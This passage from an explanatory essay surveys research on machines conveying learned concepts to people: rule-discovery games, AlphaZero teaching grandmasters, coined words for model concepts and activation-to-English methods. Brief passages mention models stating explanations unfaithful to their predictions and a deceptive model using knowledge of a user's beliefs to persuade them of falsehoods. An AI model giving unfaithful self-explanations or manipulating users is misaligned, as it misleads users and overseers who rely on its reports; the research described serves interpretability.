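| B b . . . V | No, only next to a red block | Fits | Does not fit |

A player could not tell which rule was correct from the first two structures alone, but could after seeing the third. In the test games, the player sees 32 structures with their verdicts. The researchers chose the structures so that no two rules with different meanings would both fit all 32.

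The player then has to tag 1,176 new structures correctly. Norelli and colleagues did not compare the player's wording with the secret rule because the same rule can be worded in many ways. In one game, the rule was "at most 1 blue pyramid pointing up" and the system answered "zero blue or at most 1 blue pyramid pointing up". The two rules are equivalent because a structure with no blue pieces also has at most one blue pyramid pointing up.

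### Proposing rules and testing them

The system that gave that answer is a critical rationalist network, named after Karl Popper's philosophy that knowledge grows when people propose bold conjectures and try to refute them. It has two separately trained neural networks. The generator learns to propose a rule from tagged structures, and the interpreter learns to tag a structure according to a given rule. In the main experiment, both learned from 1,438 rules, with 1,000 tagged structures per rule, without being given the meaning of "touching" or "red".

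The system plays a new game in four steps.

1. The generator reads the 32 tagged structures and proposes rules, typically 300 of them.
2. The interpreter tags the same 32 structures according to each proposed rule.
3. The system keeps the rule whose tags match the observations most often.
4. The interpreter applies that rule to the new structures.

Bad guesses from the generator do little harm, because the interpreter will usually expose them. In one comparison, the share of rules found rose from 35 to 81 per cent when the generator made 300 proposals per game instead of 10. A faulty interpreter does more harm, because it can reject the right rule or apply it wrongly.

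Norelli and colleagues compared this system with two end-to-end models, which classify a new structure directly from the 32 observations. One of these models also output a written rule. They tested all three systems on 1,132 phenomena whose rules were not equivalent to any in the training data.

| System | Rules found | New structures tagged correctly | Stated rule correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical rationalist network | 77.7% | 98.0% | 73.7% |
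| End-to-end model that also states a rule | 22.5% | 90.5% | 3.5% |
| End-to-end model that only tags | 15.6% | 89.8% | None stated |

The middle row shows that a system's stated rule may have little to do with its predictions. The model's tags pointed to the right rule in 22.5 per cent of games, but it wrote a correct rule in only 3.5 per cent. Its design didn't force the two outputs to agree. In one game, it wrote "at least 1 pyramid touching touching". Language models can also give explanations that don't match how they reached their answers.

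The critical rationalist network avoids this mismatch because its predictions come from the rule it outputs. Users can also change the rule and see the new prediction. Norelli imagines a bank whose system refuses a loan because the applicant has two unpaid loans and lives in a district where many people default. The bank could delete the part about the district and have the interpreter decide again from the unpaid loans alone.

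However, the interpreter is a neural network, so people who read the rule cannot be sure that the interpreter applies it as they would. In the main experiment, it tagged almost every structure correctly when given the right rule. After training on only 500 rules, it got about one tag in 13 wrong even with the right rule.

The learned interpreter could also interpret faulty sentences. The generator sometimes produced phrases such as "at least one pointing up", which the hand-written interpreter rejected because the word "pyramid" was missing. The learned one interpreted the phrase as referring to pyramids, the only pieces that point. This partly explains why the system found 77.7 per cent of the rules but stated only 73.7 per cent in a form that the hand-written interpreter could use.

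Norelli sees this flexibility as an advantage, since people also cope with loose language. But a machine free to interpret odd phrases could settle on meanings that people don't share, as the Facebook bots did, and predict well from rules that would mislead a human reader. In Odeen, the hand-written interpreter checks for this independently. For a real discovery, people would have to apply the stated rule to new cases and compare their answers with the machine's.

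The system had also learned enough about how words combine to state some findings in a phrase it had never seen. The researchers removed every rule containing "exactly two" from the training data but left in "exactly one", "at least two" and "at most two". The network still found 40 per cent of the 72 test rules that contained the missing phrase, while one end-to-end model found 4 per cent and the other found none.

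The number of explained examples mattered more than the number of observations of each. The network found 77.7 per cent of the new rules, and 81.3 per cent when it had ten times as many tagged structures per rule. It found only 31.9 per cent when it trained on 500 rules instead of 1,438.

### How a wrong rule can tag well

On tagging alone, the end-to-end models look nearly as good as the critical rationalist network, with about 90 per cent of tags correct against 98 per cent, because different rules often produce the same tags. Of the 117,649 structures, 34,369 fit "zero blue touching red pyramid" and 14,527 fit "zero blue touching red". Every structure in the smaller group also belongs to the larger one, so the rules differ on 19,842 structures and match on the other 83 per cent. In a game with the first rule, the end-to-end model stated the second but still tagged 85 per cent of the new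 structures correctly.

To count the rules a system found, Norelli and colleagues compared its 1,176 tags with the tags that each of the 24,794 rules would produce. The system scored a point only if its tags were closer to those of the correct rule than to those of any other. If it used a wrong rule that agreed with the right one in 99 per cent of cases, it would score 99 per cent on tagging but get no point for finding the rule.

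Like the damp-housing substitute in the lifespan example, a nearly correct rule can fail where conditions differ. The rule "zero blue touching red" would work perfectly on structures without red blocks, and a user who had tested it only on those would have no reason to doubt it, but it would often fail in a world full of red blocks.

### When no rule fits

The ordinary critical rationalist network always returns its best rule, even if that rule contradicts some of the observations. Norelli also tested a stricter version, which returns a rule only if it fits all 32 observations and otherwise returns "unknown". It found the correct rule for 861 of the 1,132 phenomena, only about 19 fewer than the ordinary version, and returned "unknown" for the other 271, so it gave no wrong rules.

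This reliability depends on the choice of observations. If the 32 structures had not distinguished between two rules, the strict version could have returned the wrong one without warning. Only someone who already knows the correct rule can choose observations that exclude all the others, and no one knows it when a scientist is working on a new problem. Norelli suggests that later systems should choose their own observations by experimenting.

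The other guarantee is that the phenomenon has an explanation in the language, which excludes the hardest cases from the previous section. For example, Odeen has no rule that a structure reads the same in both directions. Given that phenomenon, the ordinary network would output the closest rule it could find, while the strict one would probably return "unknown". Neither could add a word for symmetry, because the vocabulary is fixed and every word in the test rules also appears in the training rules. The experiments therefore don't test whether a machine could help extend a language.

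Odeen is also small enough to solve by brute force. When the interpreter tested all 24,794 rules instead of only those the generator proposed, the system found 99 per cent of the correct ones. This took about 48 seconds per game, compared with 0.8 seconds for 300 proposals. A scientist can't do the same, because there is no complete list of possible explanations to test.

Observations in Odeen are never mistaken, but scientists have to deal with faulty measurements and unrepresentative samples. *CausalGame*, a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, includes these problems in 14 games, along with hidden factors that influence both a supposed cause and its effect. AI agents design experiments, collect data and write a report explaining their solution. In the developers' tests, 29 agents built on leading language models consistently failed.

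### From the Symbol Interpretation Task to current models

Norelli and colleagues turned Odeen into a multiple-choice test for language models, the Symbol Interpretation Task. It was part of BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks by 450 authors. In each question, the model received names for a set of emojis and two rows of six emojis, and had to choose which of five sentences was consistent with both rows. In harder versions, the names were meaningless or spelled backwards, so that "red" became "der".

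The language models of 2022 did no better than chance (20 per cent). The largest version of Google's PaLM scored 21.9 per cent. The best human participants answered every question correctly, but the average participant scored about 37 per cent, so Norelli's description of the task as fully solved by humans is true only of the best. Because the models failed even the simplest version, the harder versions could not show how well the models coped when symbols changed meaning.

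Newer models have done far better in similar games that require them to state a rule in their own words. *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?* (Louapre, 2026), a study for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, tested language models on the card game Eleusis, in which a secret rule determines which cards a player may add to a line. The model plays a card, learns whether the rule allows it and writes down its best guess at the rule. Another language model turns the guess into code, and a simulation checks whether the code allows the same cards as the real rule. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro eventually solved 97 per cent of its 78 rounds.

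The check was lenient in that a guess had to be right only for the rest of the current round. If the rule is "same colour as the previous card" and the first card is red, only red cards can follow, so "only red cards" counted as correct. This is a reasonable way to score the game, but anyone who applied that answer to a new round starting with a black card would be wrong immediately.

Models also found rules more easily when a familiar word described them. "Only face cards" was easier to find than "only aces, twos and threes", although the two are equally complex as computer code. This suggests that language models first try concepts people already have, which makes their answers easier to read but could lead them to miss a regularity that has no name. The evidence on familiarity is mixed, however. In *HERO'S JOURNEY*, Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) had models infer hidden rules in text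 adventures and found that changing the surface meaning of the words made very little difference.

Most of the models in Louapre's study were overconfident in their guesses. Rules they gave an 80 per cent chance of being right were often right only about 20 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2 Pro's estimates were much more accurate, but it was so cautious that it waited an average of 4.6 turns after finding the right rule before committing to it. These models lacked the strict Odeen network's simple test against selected observations, which could determine when to withhold an answer.

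The experiments a model chooses can also mislead it. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) gave models three items and asked them to find the category that defined the rule. Suppose the items are a bat, a bird and a dormouse and the rule is "animals". A model that guesses "vertebrates" and tests only vertebrates will get a "yes" every time. To discover that its guess is too narrow, it has to try something the guess excludes, such as a beetle.

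The best of the 12 models found the rule in 75 per cent of games, and models that mostly sought confirmation did worse. It can be hard to detect that an explanation is too narrow, because it agrees with every observation the model has collected. Someone who relied on the explanation "vertebrates" would judge bats and birds correctly but beetles wrongly.

*Playing ZendoWorld* (2026) comes closer to the original board game, using pictures of three-dimensional coloured blocks and pyramids. A player sees one scene that fits a hidden rule and one that doesn't, then designs new scenes to test its ideas. To win, it must state a logically equivalent rule after seeing no more than 30 scenes. GPT-5.6 Terra won 33.6 per cent of games from pictures and 58.6 per cent from exact written descriptions, so difficulty in seeing the scenes explains only some of its failures. The researchers ran it with low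 reasoning effort, and more effort might have improved both figures.

Human players won 73.3 per cent of their games, although they played only six of the benchmark's 28. They correctly predicted the verdict on only 53.9 per cent of scenes. One AI system that kept a weighted list of possible rules predicted 80.7 per cent correctly but won 15.7 per cent of its games. As in Odeen, a player could predict well without finding the rule. Here the players chose the scenes themselves, which may explain part of the contrast, because a player learns little from a scene whose verdict is easy to predict. The systems built on language models designed less informative scenes than a program that generated them at random.

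Human languages offer a more realistic version of the communication problem. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026) uses puzzles from the International Linguistics Olympiad, in which contestants work out the structure of an unfamiliar language from a few examples. According to the paper, earlier studies consistently found that even leading models were weak at such puzzles. A model could score low because it failed to find the grammatical rule or because it found the rule and misapplied it.

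*Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* (2026) tests the first step alone by asking models only for the rule. Even this was hard for them once the researchers had prevented them from recognising the language and recalling what they knew about it. The models then tended to give whichever answer is true of most languages. Such an answer can be clear, plausible and even correct, although the model did not work it out from the examples.

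## Teaching chess grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), a team from Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, searched the chess program AlphaZero for ideas that do not appear in human games. They then tried to teach some of these ideas to four of the world's best players without using words, whereas Norelli's systems had to state their findings in words.

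Like OLIVAW, AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search and learned only by playing against itself. It plays chess far better than any person. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) searched its activations for chess concepts that people had already named, and found that it had rediscovered many of them. Schut and colleagues wanted to find concepts that didn't have names.

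### Finding a concept that has no name

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for a task and contains nothing irrelevant. They represent each concept as a direction in the network's activations. The network processes a position in successive layers of units, and the activations at any one layer form a list of numbers, z. The direction is another list of the same length, v, which gives each unit a weight. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives v · z, a score for how strongly the concept is present.

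A probe trained on labelled positions can find the weights for a familiar concept but not for an unknown one, so the team used AlphaZero's own choices. In any position, its search considers many continuations and prefers one. If there was a reason for the preference, something should be more present along the preferred line than along a poorer one. The team therefore looked for weights that satisfy

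v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t,

where z⁺ₜ is the list of activations t moves into the preferred line and z⁻ₜ is the list at the same point in the poorer line. The scores have to differ by some margin, since otherwise a list of zeros would do.

Suppose a layer has only three units. The preferred line produces the activations (2, 5, 1) and then (3, 4, 1), and the poorer line produces (2, 3, 2) and then (3, 1, 2). The weights (0, 1, 0) pick out the second unit, which is higher for the preferred line at both steps (5 against 3, then 4 against 1). Many other weights would also separate the two lines. The method chooses the weights whose absolute values have the smallest sum, which tends to set most of them to zero. This matters in AlphaZero because one of the layers the team studied has 16,384 units.

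One pair of lines would leave too much to chance, so the team added poorer lines that branch off after the first or second move, each adding more conditions. They reversed the inequality for plans meant to avoid something, and ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally. The method can miss concepts that are not stored as a single direction.

To find positions likely to contain advanced ideas, the team also kept only those where two versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo scale, which rates playing strength. The stronger one would score only about 61 per cent against the weaker, so AlphaZero had learned the ideas separating them late in its training.

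### Two filters

The team removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates by testing whether each could be taught to a student. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 per cent of the positions exemplifying the concept. The team trained it to imitate the final version on some of these positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they also trained the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it improved much less.

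The other filter measured novelty. The team passed grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's own games through the network and extracted the main directions in which the activations varied for each set. They then tried to rebuild each concept from the human games' directions, and again from the same number of directions from AlphaZero's games. A concept passed only if the AlphaZero version was closer, however many directions they allowed. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, so about 175 of 10,000 candidates would survive both filters.

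There was some evidence that such concepts existed. At the network's 19th layer, the representations of AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions and those of the grandmasters' games in 7,857, even though AlphaZero's boards were no more varied. But grandmasters may know a concept that is missing from their games because they avoid playing it when it is risky or hard to calculate, and the novelty filter would let that concept through.

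### The test with four grandmasters

Michie, whose definition of an expert system required it to give explanations, later set a standard for machine learning too. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), he called a machine "ultra-strong" only if it communicated what it had learned to people and they could then use it. On this view, the strongest test is whether people can afterwards solve problems they could not solve before.

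Schut and colleagues ran a small test of this kind. According to a chess blogger's account on Lichess, *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, the players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each studied three or four concepts, and no two players studied the same one, because the team wanted to try as many as possible.

1. Before any teaching, the player chose a move in four positions per concept.
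2. The player then saw the same positions with AlphaZero's preferred continuations.
3. Finally, the player chose a move in new positions that exemplified the same concepts.

The team assigned positions to the first and last phases at random and counted a move as correct if AlphaZero would have played it. Nobody described any concept to the players or told them which positions belonged together.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
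|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

All four players improved. (The published table gives the last player's gain as 6 points, which would fit a score of 7 out of 16.) Together they went from 13 correct moves out of 52 (25 per cent) to 24 out of 51 (47 per cent). Even after studying AlphaZero's solutions, some of the strongest players alive missed its move about half the time.

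### A bishop that goes the long way round

In one of the published positions, White is about to make the ninth move. The grandmaster chose to put a bishop on the square e3, a natural move that brings out a piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero moves the bishop to g5 instead. Black can attack it there by moving a pawn from h7 to h6, and the bishop then retreats to e3, so the only difference is that Black's pawn is now on h6.

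That difference decides a line several moves later. White captures a pawn with the queen, and Black moves a knight to uncover an attack on the queen. White takes the knight instead of saving the queen. Black then takes the queen with a bishop, and White takes the bishop. By the usual count, White has given up a queen worth nine points for two pieces worth six. But the pawn on h6 has left Black's king exposed, and AlphaZero evaluates White's position as better, whereas White would be losing if the pawn were still on h7.

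Another position for the same concept looks quite different. AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares to push a pawn in front of White's own king, and in one line White sacrifices that pawn. The grandmaster, who had missed this move too, called it useful but said the pawn push was "not natural". The grandmaster had solved none of the first four positions, but solved two of the four new ones after studying the concept.

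Schut and colleagues admit that it may not be obvious what the two positions have in common. They suggest that the concept involves exploiting tactical weaknesses for long-term ends, and they found links between its direction and the directions for two familiar concepts, space and recapture. They warn that their descriptions may not capture it fully. The player learned something from the examples but had no statement to learn from, and so no explanation in the sense used here.

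The Lichess blogger doubts that the grandmasters lacked a concept. Players know that provoking a pawn move can weaken a king, but they often see an idea and reject it because they overlook one strong move further on. Here that move is the capture of the knight, and AlphaZero may have found it just by calculating better. The objection accounts well for this position but less well for the grandmasters' improvement, since looking at a dozen solved positions is unlikely to make a grandmaster much better at calculating. Something else changed between the two tests, though not necessarily their knowledge of a concept.

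### How much four players can show

The results for individual concepts are encouraging but limited. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2. If each of the ten scores that changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of eight or more rises would have been about 5 per cent. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error (the typical size of chance variation in an average) of 0.12, and call the gain statistically significant. That standard error is hard to reconcile with their other figures. A net gain of 11 puzzles from eight rises and two falls implies a standard error of at least 0.3 across the concepts, which makes the result considerably weaker, though still suggestive.

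The study had no control group. By the last phase, each player had seen at least a dozen positions in which AlphaZero's answer was often surprising, and might have learned only to distrust the obvious move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and respond that players at this level should be harder to prime than weaker players because they already search for hidden ideas routinely. This is plausible, but the team could have tested it. Each grandmaster studied different concepts, so the team could have given each one some puzzles from another player's set. If the players had improved on those puzzles too, that would have suggested a general change of attitude. The team had made a similar comparison with the student network, where examples of a concept worked better than random positions.

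Random assignment guards against deliberately choosing easier puzzles for the final phase, but with four puzzles per concept in each set, one set could easily have been harder by chance. The team also mentions this, and adds that overthinking could have lowered some scores. One player, Kramnik, was unusually well prepared because he had already helped investigate how AlphaZero plays, as a co-author of the earlier study by McGrath and colleagues.

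Schut and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and say they would need a larger one to draw firm conclusions. Repeating the original exactly would be difficult, because DeepMind has not released AlphaZero's code or games and the team has kept the grandmasters' individual answers private.

### A larger experiment with a control group

Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, tested learning from a machine in an experiment with 1,155 people and a control group, and registered their predictions in advance. The task was much simpler than chess. Players made ten moves through a network of nodes and won or lost a fixed number of points on each link they followed. Players who avoided losses could win at most 200 points per move, or 2,000 in total, while those who accepted three losses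 of 50 reached links worth 400 each, for a total of up to 2,650.

People rarely discover this, because they dislike taking a loss first. A small neural network learned it after about five minutes of training. Brinkmann and colleagues set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of them, three of the eight first-generation players were machines, and all later players were human. Each player after the first generation saw the scores of five players from the previous one, chose one to learn from, and watched that player's moves on four networks. They knew that some players might be machines but not which ones. They then had to solve new networks alone.

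Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations found the strategy. In all 15 populations that began with machines, people learned it from the machines' moves, and in 9 of them it survived in every later generation, after the machines were gone. Every network was new, so players could not have succeeded by copying a particular route.

Between 30 and 50 per cent of the people in those populations also described the strategy when the researchers asked how they had approached the task, although nobody had described it to them. The grandmasters never put what they had learned into words as clearly. But the strategy was to accept a loss now for a larger gain later, which is an idea people already have and can easily state. The experiment shows that people can learn by example a strategy they seldom find for themselves, but it leaves open whether they can learn a concept with no human counterpart.

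Brinkmann and colleagues also describe limits to such teaching. In pilot versions of the task, people could not learn or pass on strategies that needed long, exact sequences of moves. In computer simulations, a strategy that was hard to pass on died out even when it was better. They cite AlphaFold as a machine whose discoveries have not yet given people new intuitions. The test that *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recommends for science is still a proposal.

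### What players have learned from engines outside the laboratory

Go professionals have trained with AI for years, and their play has changed. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) quotes Lanctot, who worked on AlphaGo, on a 2023 paper in which Shin and colleagues found that human players had improved. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) examined professional games from 1980 to 2026. It measured how strongly the fates of different groups of stones depended on one another, which it calls strategic tension. Professionals after 2016 left more of the board unresolved than their predecessors, which brought their play closer to that of the engines.

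The title claims more than such data can establish. Tension began to rise after 2008, eight years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, although it rose fastest after that match. The researchers point out that Go programs were already improving by then, but players may also have been learning from each other. Human players still make more errors as fights accumulate, so professionals may have adopted the kind of position engines play without fully learning how to handle it.

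Access to an engine may do little for ordinary players. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) sampled 3,000 people who had played a computer opponent on Lichess and checked whether those who reviewed more of those games with AI later played better against humans. Most of the measured effects were too small to distinguish from zero, though one analysis found a slight benefit from reviewing losses. The players chose what to review, so this is weak evidence about cause. Reviewing one's latest game with an engine is also very different from studying a dozen positions that somebody has selected because they share an idea.

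### Later attempts to find the concepts and describe them

Other researchers have looked for concepts in chess programs that anyone can inspect. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) extends the comparison of better and worse lines to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, and sorts the resulting concepts into types. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent in deeper ones. They describe the deeper layers as drifting towards alien representations, though the figures show only that human concepts are harder to detect there.

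Putting an engine's ideas into words has proved harder than finding examples of them. *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* (2024) used directions in Leela's activations to guide a language model's chess commentary, but only for concepts that already had names in Stockfish 8, an older engine.

Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, asked language models why Stockfish prefers one move to another. They gave each model four positions that could arise from the better move and four that could arise from the weaker one, and asked for a feature that only the first group had. They then tested the feature on 24 unseen positions. Eight of these were near misses, in which the player had begun with the better move but later lost the advantage. A feature such as "Black has a pawn on d6" might fit all the examples but fail on every near miss. The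 feature's score was its accuracy on the kind of position where it was least accurate.

Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 3.1 per cent when simply asked. It scored 29.6 per cent, the best result of any model, when it first collected features that were more common in winning positions than in losing ones and then chose from them. These features separate good positions from bad, but Press and Golubev do not claim that the features reproduce the engine's reasoning.

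Fifteen titled players compared the explanations and preferred those from the improved method in 60 per cent of their 232 choices, though this could be due to chance. No one tested whether reading the explanations helped the players choose better moves. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) points out the same gap in research on how people and AI work together.

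### A channel that AlphaZero did not build

The grandmaster study gives the shutdown argument little support. AlphaZero had no language and no communicative competence. It did not choose examples to suit a listener or notice when a player was confused. If the grandmasters learned a new idea from it, it was because researchers had searched its activations, thrown out nearly all the candidate concepts, and turned the rest into chess puzzles, which grandmasters have learned from since childhood. DeepMind built AlphaZero to win games and valued it for that long before anyone tried to learn its concepts. The team hoped that people would benefit from being taught these concepts, which is a reason for designers to make such teaching possible but has nothing to do with whether the system survives.

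Successful teaching may even make a system easier to switch off. In the experiment by Brinkmann and colleagues, most of the populations that learned from machines kept the strategy after the machines were gone. If the machine in Cappelen and Dever's example taught the town's inspectors to recognise a gloobish building, the town could do without the machine.

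## New words and dialogue as ways to convey machine concepts

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves had examples to learn from but no name for what the examples had in common, so they could not easily ask about the idea or mention it to another player. Researchers have also tried to put machine concepts into language by coining words for them, having the machine teach its user in conversation, and translating activations into English.

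### Coining a word

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* argues that a useful word is neither too specific nor too vague. Nobody needs a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table, and "thing" is so general that it conveys very little. Similarly, a full record of a network's arithmetic is too specific, while saying that AlphaZero will give up pieces for a better position is too vague to predict its moves. The paper proposes creating new words, or neologisms, at a level between the two.

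A language model begins by converting each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that the rest of the network works from. To coin a word w, the researchers add it to the model's vocabulary with an embedding of its own, E. They then collect prompts that contain w, and pair each prompt x with a preferred answer y₊, which shows the concept, and a rejected answer y₋, which does not. Training searches for the embedding that minimises

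the average of L(x, y₊, y₋) over all the examples,

where the loss L is smaller when the model favours the preferred answer over the rejected one. Training changes only the few thousand numbers in E and leaves the rest of the model fixed. The model therefore treats any prompt without the new word exactly as it did before.

In two of the paper's demonstrations, the researchers taught a human concept to Gemma, a small language model from Google. When they asked for answers of 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words, Gemma never kept to the required length. It complied much more often once they replaced "ensure" in the request with a coined word. They also had Gemma guess a secret number from 1 to 9. Random guessing would find the number within ten tries about 69 per cent of the time (1 − (8/9)¹⁰ ≈ 0.69), but Gemma mostly guessed 5 or 7, so even 100 tries would succeed only about 20 per cent of the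 time. Its chances improved greatly when the researchers used a coined word for varied answers.

Another demonstration uses one of the machine's own concepts, what Gemma counts as a good answer. Gemma answered each question several times and scored its own answers out of 5. The researchers then trained a new word, "good" with a subscript m for "machine", using the highest-scoring answer as the preferred one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. When asked for something "extremely good" in this sense, Gemma gave answers that scored 3.8 on average, against 3.2 for "extremely not good". The gap is small, partly because Gemma tended to give everything a 4. When the researchers asked for a tiramisu recipe, "extremely good" produced an effusive one and "extremely not good" a refusal to share unsafe recipes. The training had never paired the new word with "not", so Gemma combined the two by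 itself.

### Asking the model what the word means

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven simple concepts in a newer version of Gemma, using only answers that fitted each concept and no descriptions of it. They then asked the model to define the words. Gemma described the word for incorrect answers as meaning "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers".

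A model could easily make up such a definition, so the researchers tested each one by substitution. They removed the coined word from the prompt, put Gemma's own description in its place, and calculated

share of gap closed = (new score − usual score) / (training score − usual score).

For example, Gemma's answers normally averaged 42.9 sentences, while the training answers for the single-sentence concept averaged 1.2. A description that brought the average down to 22 sentences would close about half the gap. The researchers tested both single synonyms offered by Gemma and longer descriptions. To produce the descriptions, they asked Gemma twelve questions about each word and had Gemini, a more powerful Google model, condense the replies into one instruction.

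| Concept | Coined word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

A figure above 100 per cent means the answers went further than the training examples. On average, the long descriptions did nearly as well as the coined words, but they failed to convey the frequent use of "like". Hewitt and colleagues suspect that even the 32 per cent score there may be a by-product of the method, because Gemma may have used "like" a lot in its replies and Gemini may have detected this without finding a definition.

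They also trained three words together, one each for answers that were short, answers that were full of numbers, and answers to which Gemini assigned a higher probability than a reference answer. The last is the closest to a machine concept, because a person can't tell from reading an answer what probability Gemini would assign it. Gemma produced such answers 67 per cent of the time when the prompt contained the coined word, and 28 per cent when it contained five examples instead. For short answers, examples worked better, with 92 per cent against 74 per cent for the coined word.

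### Words that work only on machines

A word can steer a model reliably and still mean little to a person. Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of the coined word for single-sentence answers, and one of its suggestions was "lack". Adding "Give me a lack answer" to their questions reduced Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced a Gemini model's median answer from 37 sentences to 4, although nobody had taught Gemini the coined word. A person would probably ask what a lack answer was. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms.

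Some of the odd synonyms may come from the training method. Each new word's embedding starts as a copy of an existing word's embedding, and the new word for frequent use of "like" started from "single". Gemma's synonyms for the new word were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single", which suggests that they partly reflect the starting word.

Even a description in clear English can succeed for the wrong reason. The long description of the word for wrong answers closed 127 per cent of the gap, the highest figure in the table. But the description was an instruction to reply with a random word or string of characters, which scores as a wrong answer, and it never mentioned giving incorrect information. Someone who learned the concept from it would fail to recognise an ordinary mistake, such as a wrong date in a well-written paragraph.

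The substitution test does not detect these problems because its reader is a machine. It shows that the description means something to Gemma, which in Norelli's terms is only one interpreter. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* acknowledges that being able to refer to a concept is different from understanding it. The paper predicts that coined words will help mainly with concepts just beyond what the learner already knows.

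To test whether a person has understood Gemma's "good", researchers could show them 100 new pairs of answers and ask which one in each pair Gemma had scored higher. If the person went from 50 right, about what guessing would get, to 85 after studying the word, they would have learned a good deal from it. A score that stayed at 50 would mean they had learned nothing useful, however well the word steered Gemma. Both papers instead measured how their words affected models.

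Coined words provide part of grammatical competence, since they combine with words such as "not" and "extremely". They also help with strategic competence by filling a gap in the vocabulary. So far, however, only humans can write them. Hewitt and colleagues let Gemma respond to the new words in prompts but did not let it produce them.

### A machine that teaches its user

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, from Google DeepMind, proposes that a model explain itself in conversation. The model would keep track of what its user knows and adapt its teaching accordingly, and the user would gradually learn to predict the model. The model would also take the initiative, for instance by offering a clarification unasked.

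The proposal gives hypothetical examples. In one, a language model with AlphaZero's knowledge of chess teaches a player a concept labelled "super_chess_37". The model finds out that the player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, and sets puzzles at that level. Unlike the grandmasters in the AlphaZero study, the player can ask questions. In another example, researchers switch off or amplify parts of a model while it describes the effects, much as surgeons talk to patients who are awake during brain surgery.

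If this worked, it would add the sociolinguistic and discourse competence that new words alone don't provide, and the model could correct misunderstandings as they arose. Today's language models can already hold a long conversation, but it is harder to make sure that what they teach about themselves is true.

After the conversation, researchers would test the user on new cases and compare the user's verdicts with the machine's. If they can't get the machine's verdicts, they would measure whether the user has improved at a task, such as winning chess games.

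The paper reports no user study, and it explains why a good one would be difficult. The user's questions help determine what the model says next, so no two people get the same lesson and researchers can't easily isolate what caused any difference in learning. The paper suggests using language models in place of human learners during development, with people as the final test. But the case of "lack" shows how this substitution could mislead, because a model might learn from lessons that would baffle a person. *Agentic-imodels* (2026), which develops interpretability tools for AI agents, also uses language models as test readers and says it is unclear how well the results apply to people.

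A more basic problem is that models often don't know why they behave as they do. The proposal compares them to native speakers, who form correct sentences but can seldom state the rules of their grammar. The user and the model would try new cases together, in the hope of working out the reasons. The proposal also notes that this method may be unsuitable for a deceptive model, since knowing what a user believes makes it easier to persuade them of something false.

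### Translating activations into English

Models can hold information that they fail to report when asked. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave texts to Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, and asked it for the author's age group or native language, or the period of writing. With almost all of the 32 wordings they tried, Qwen was more accurate when it read English descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself.

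A natural language autoencoder wrote those descriptions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic and describe it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). It uses two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives a single activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards the verbaliser when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, and adjusts the reconstructor to bring it closer.

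The researchers score the pair by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation).

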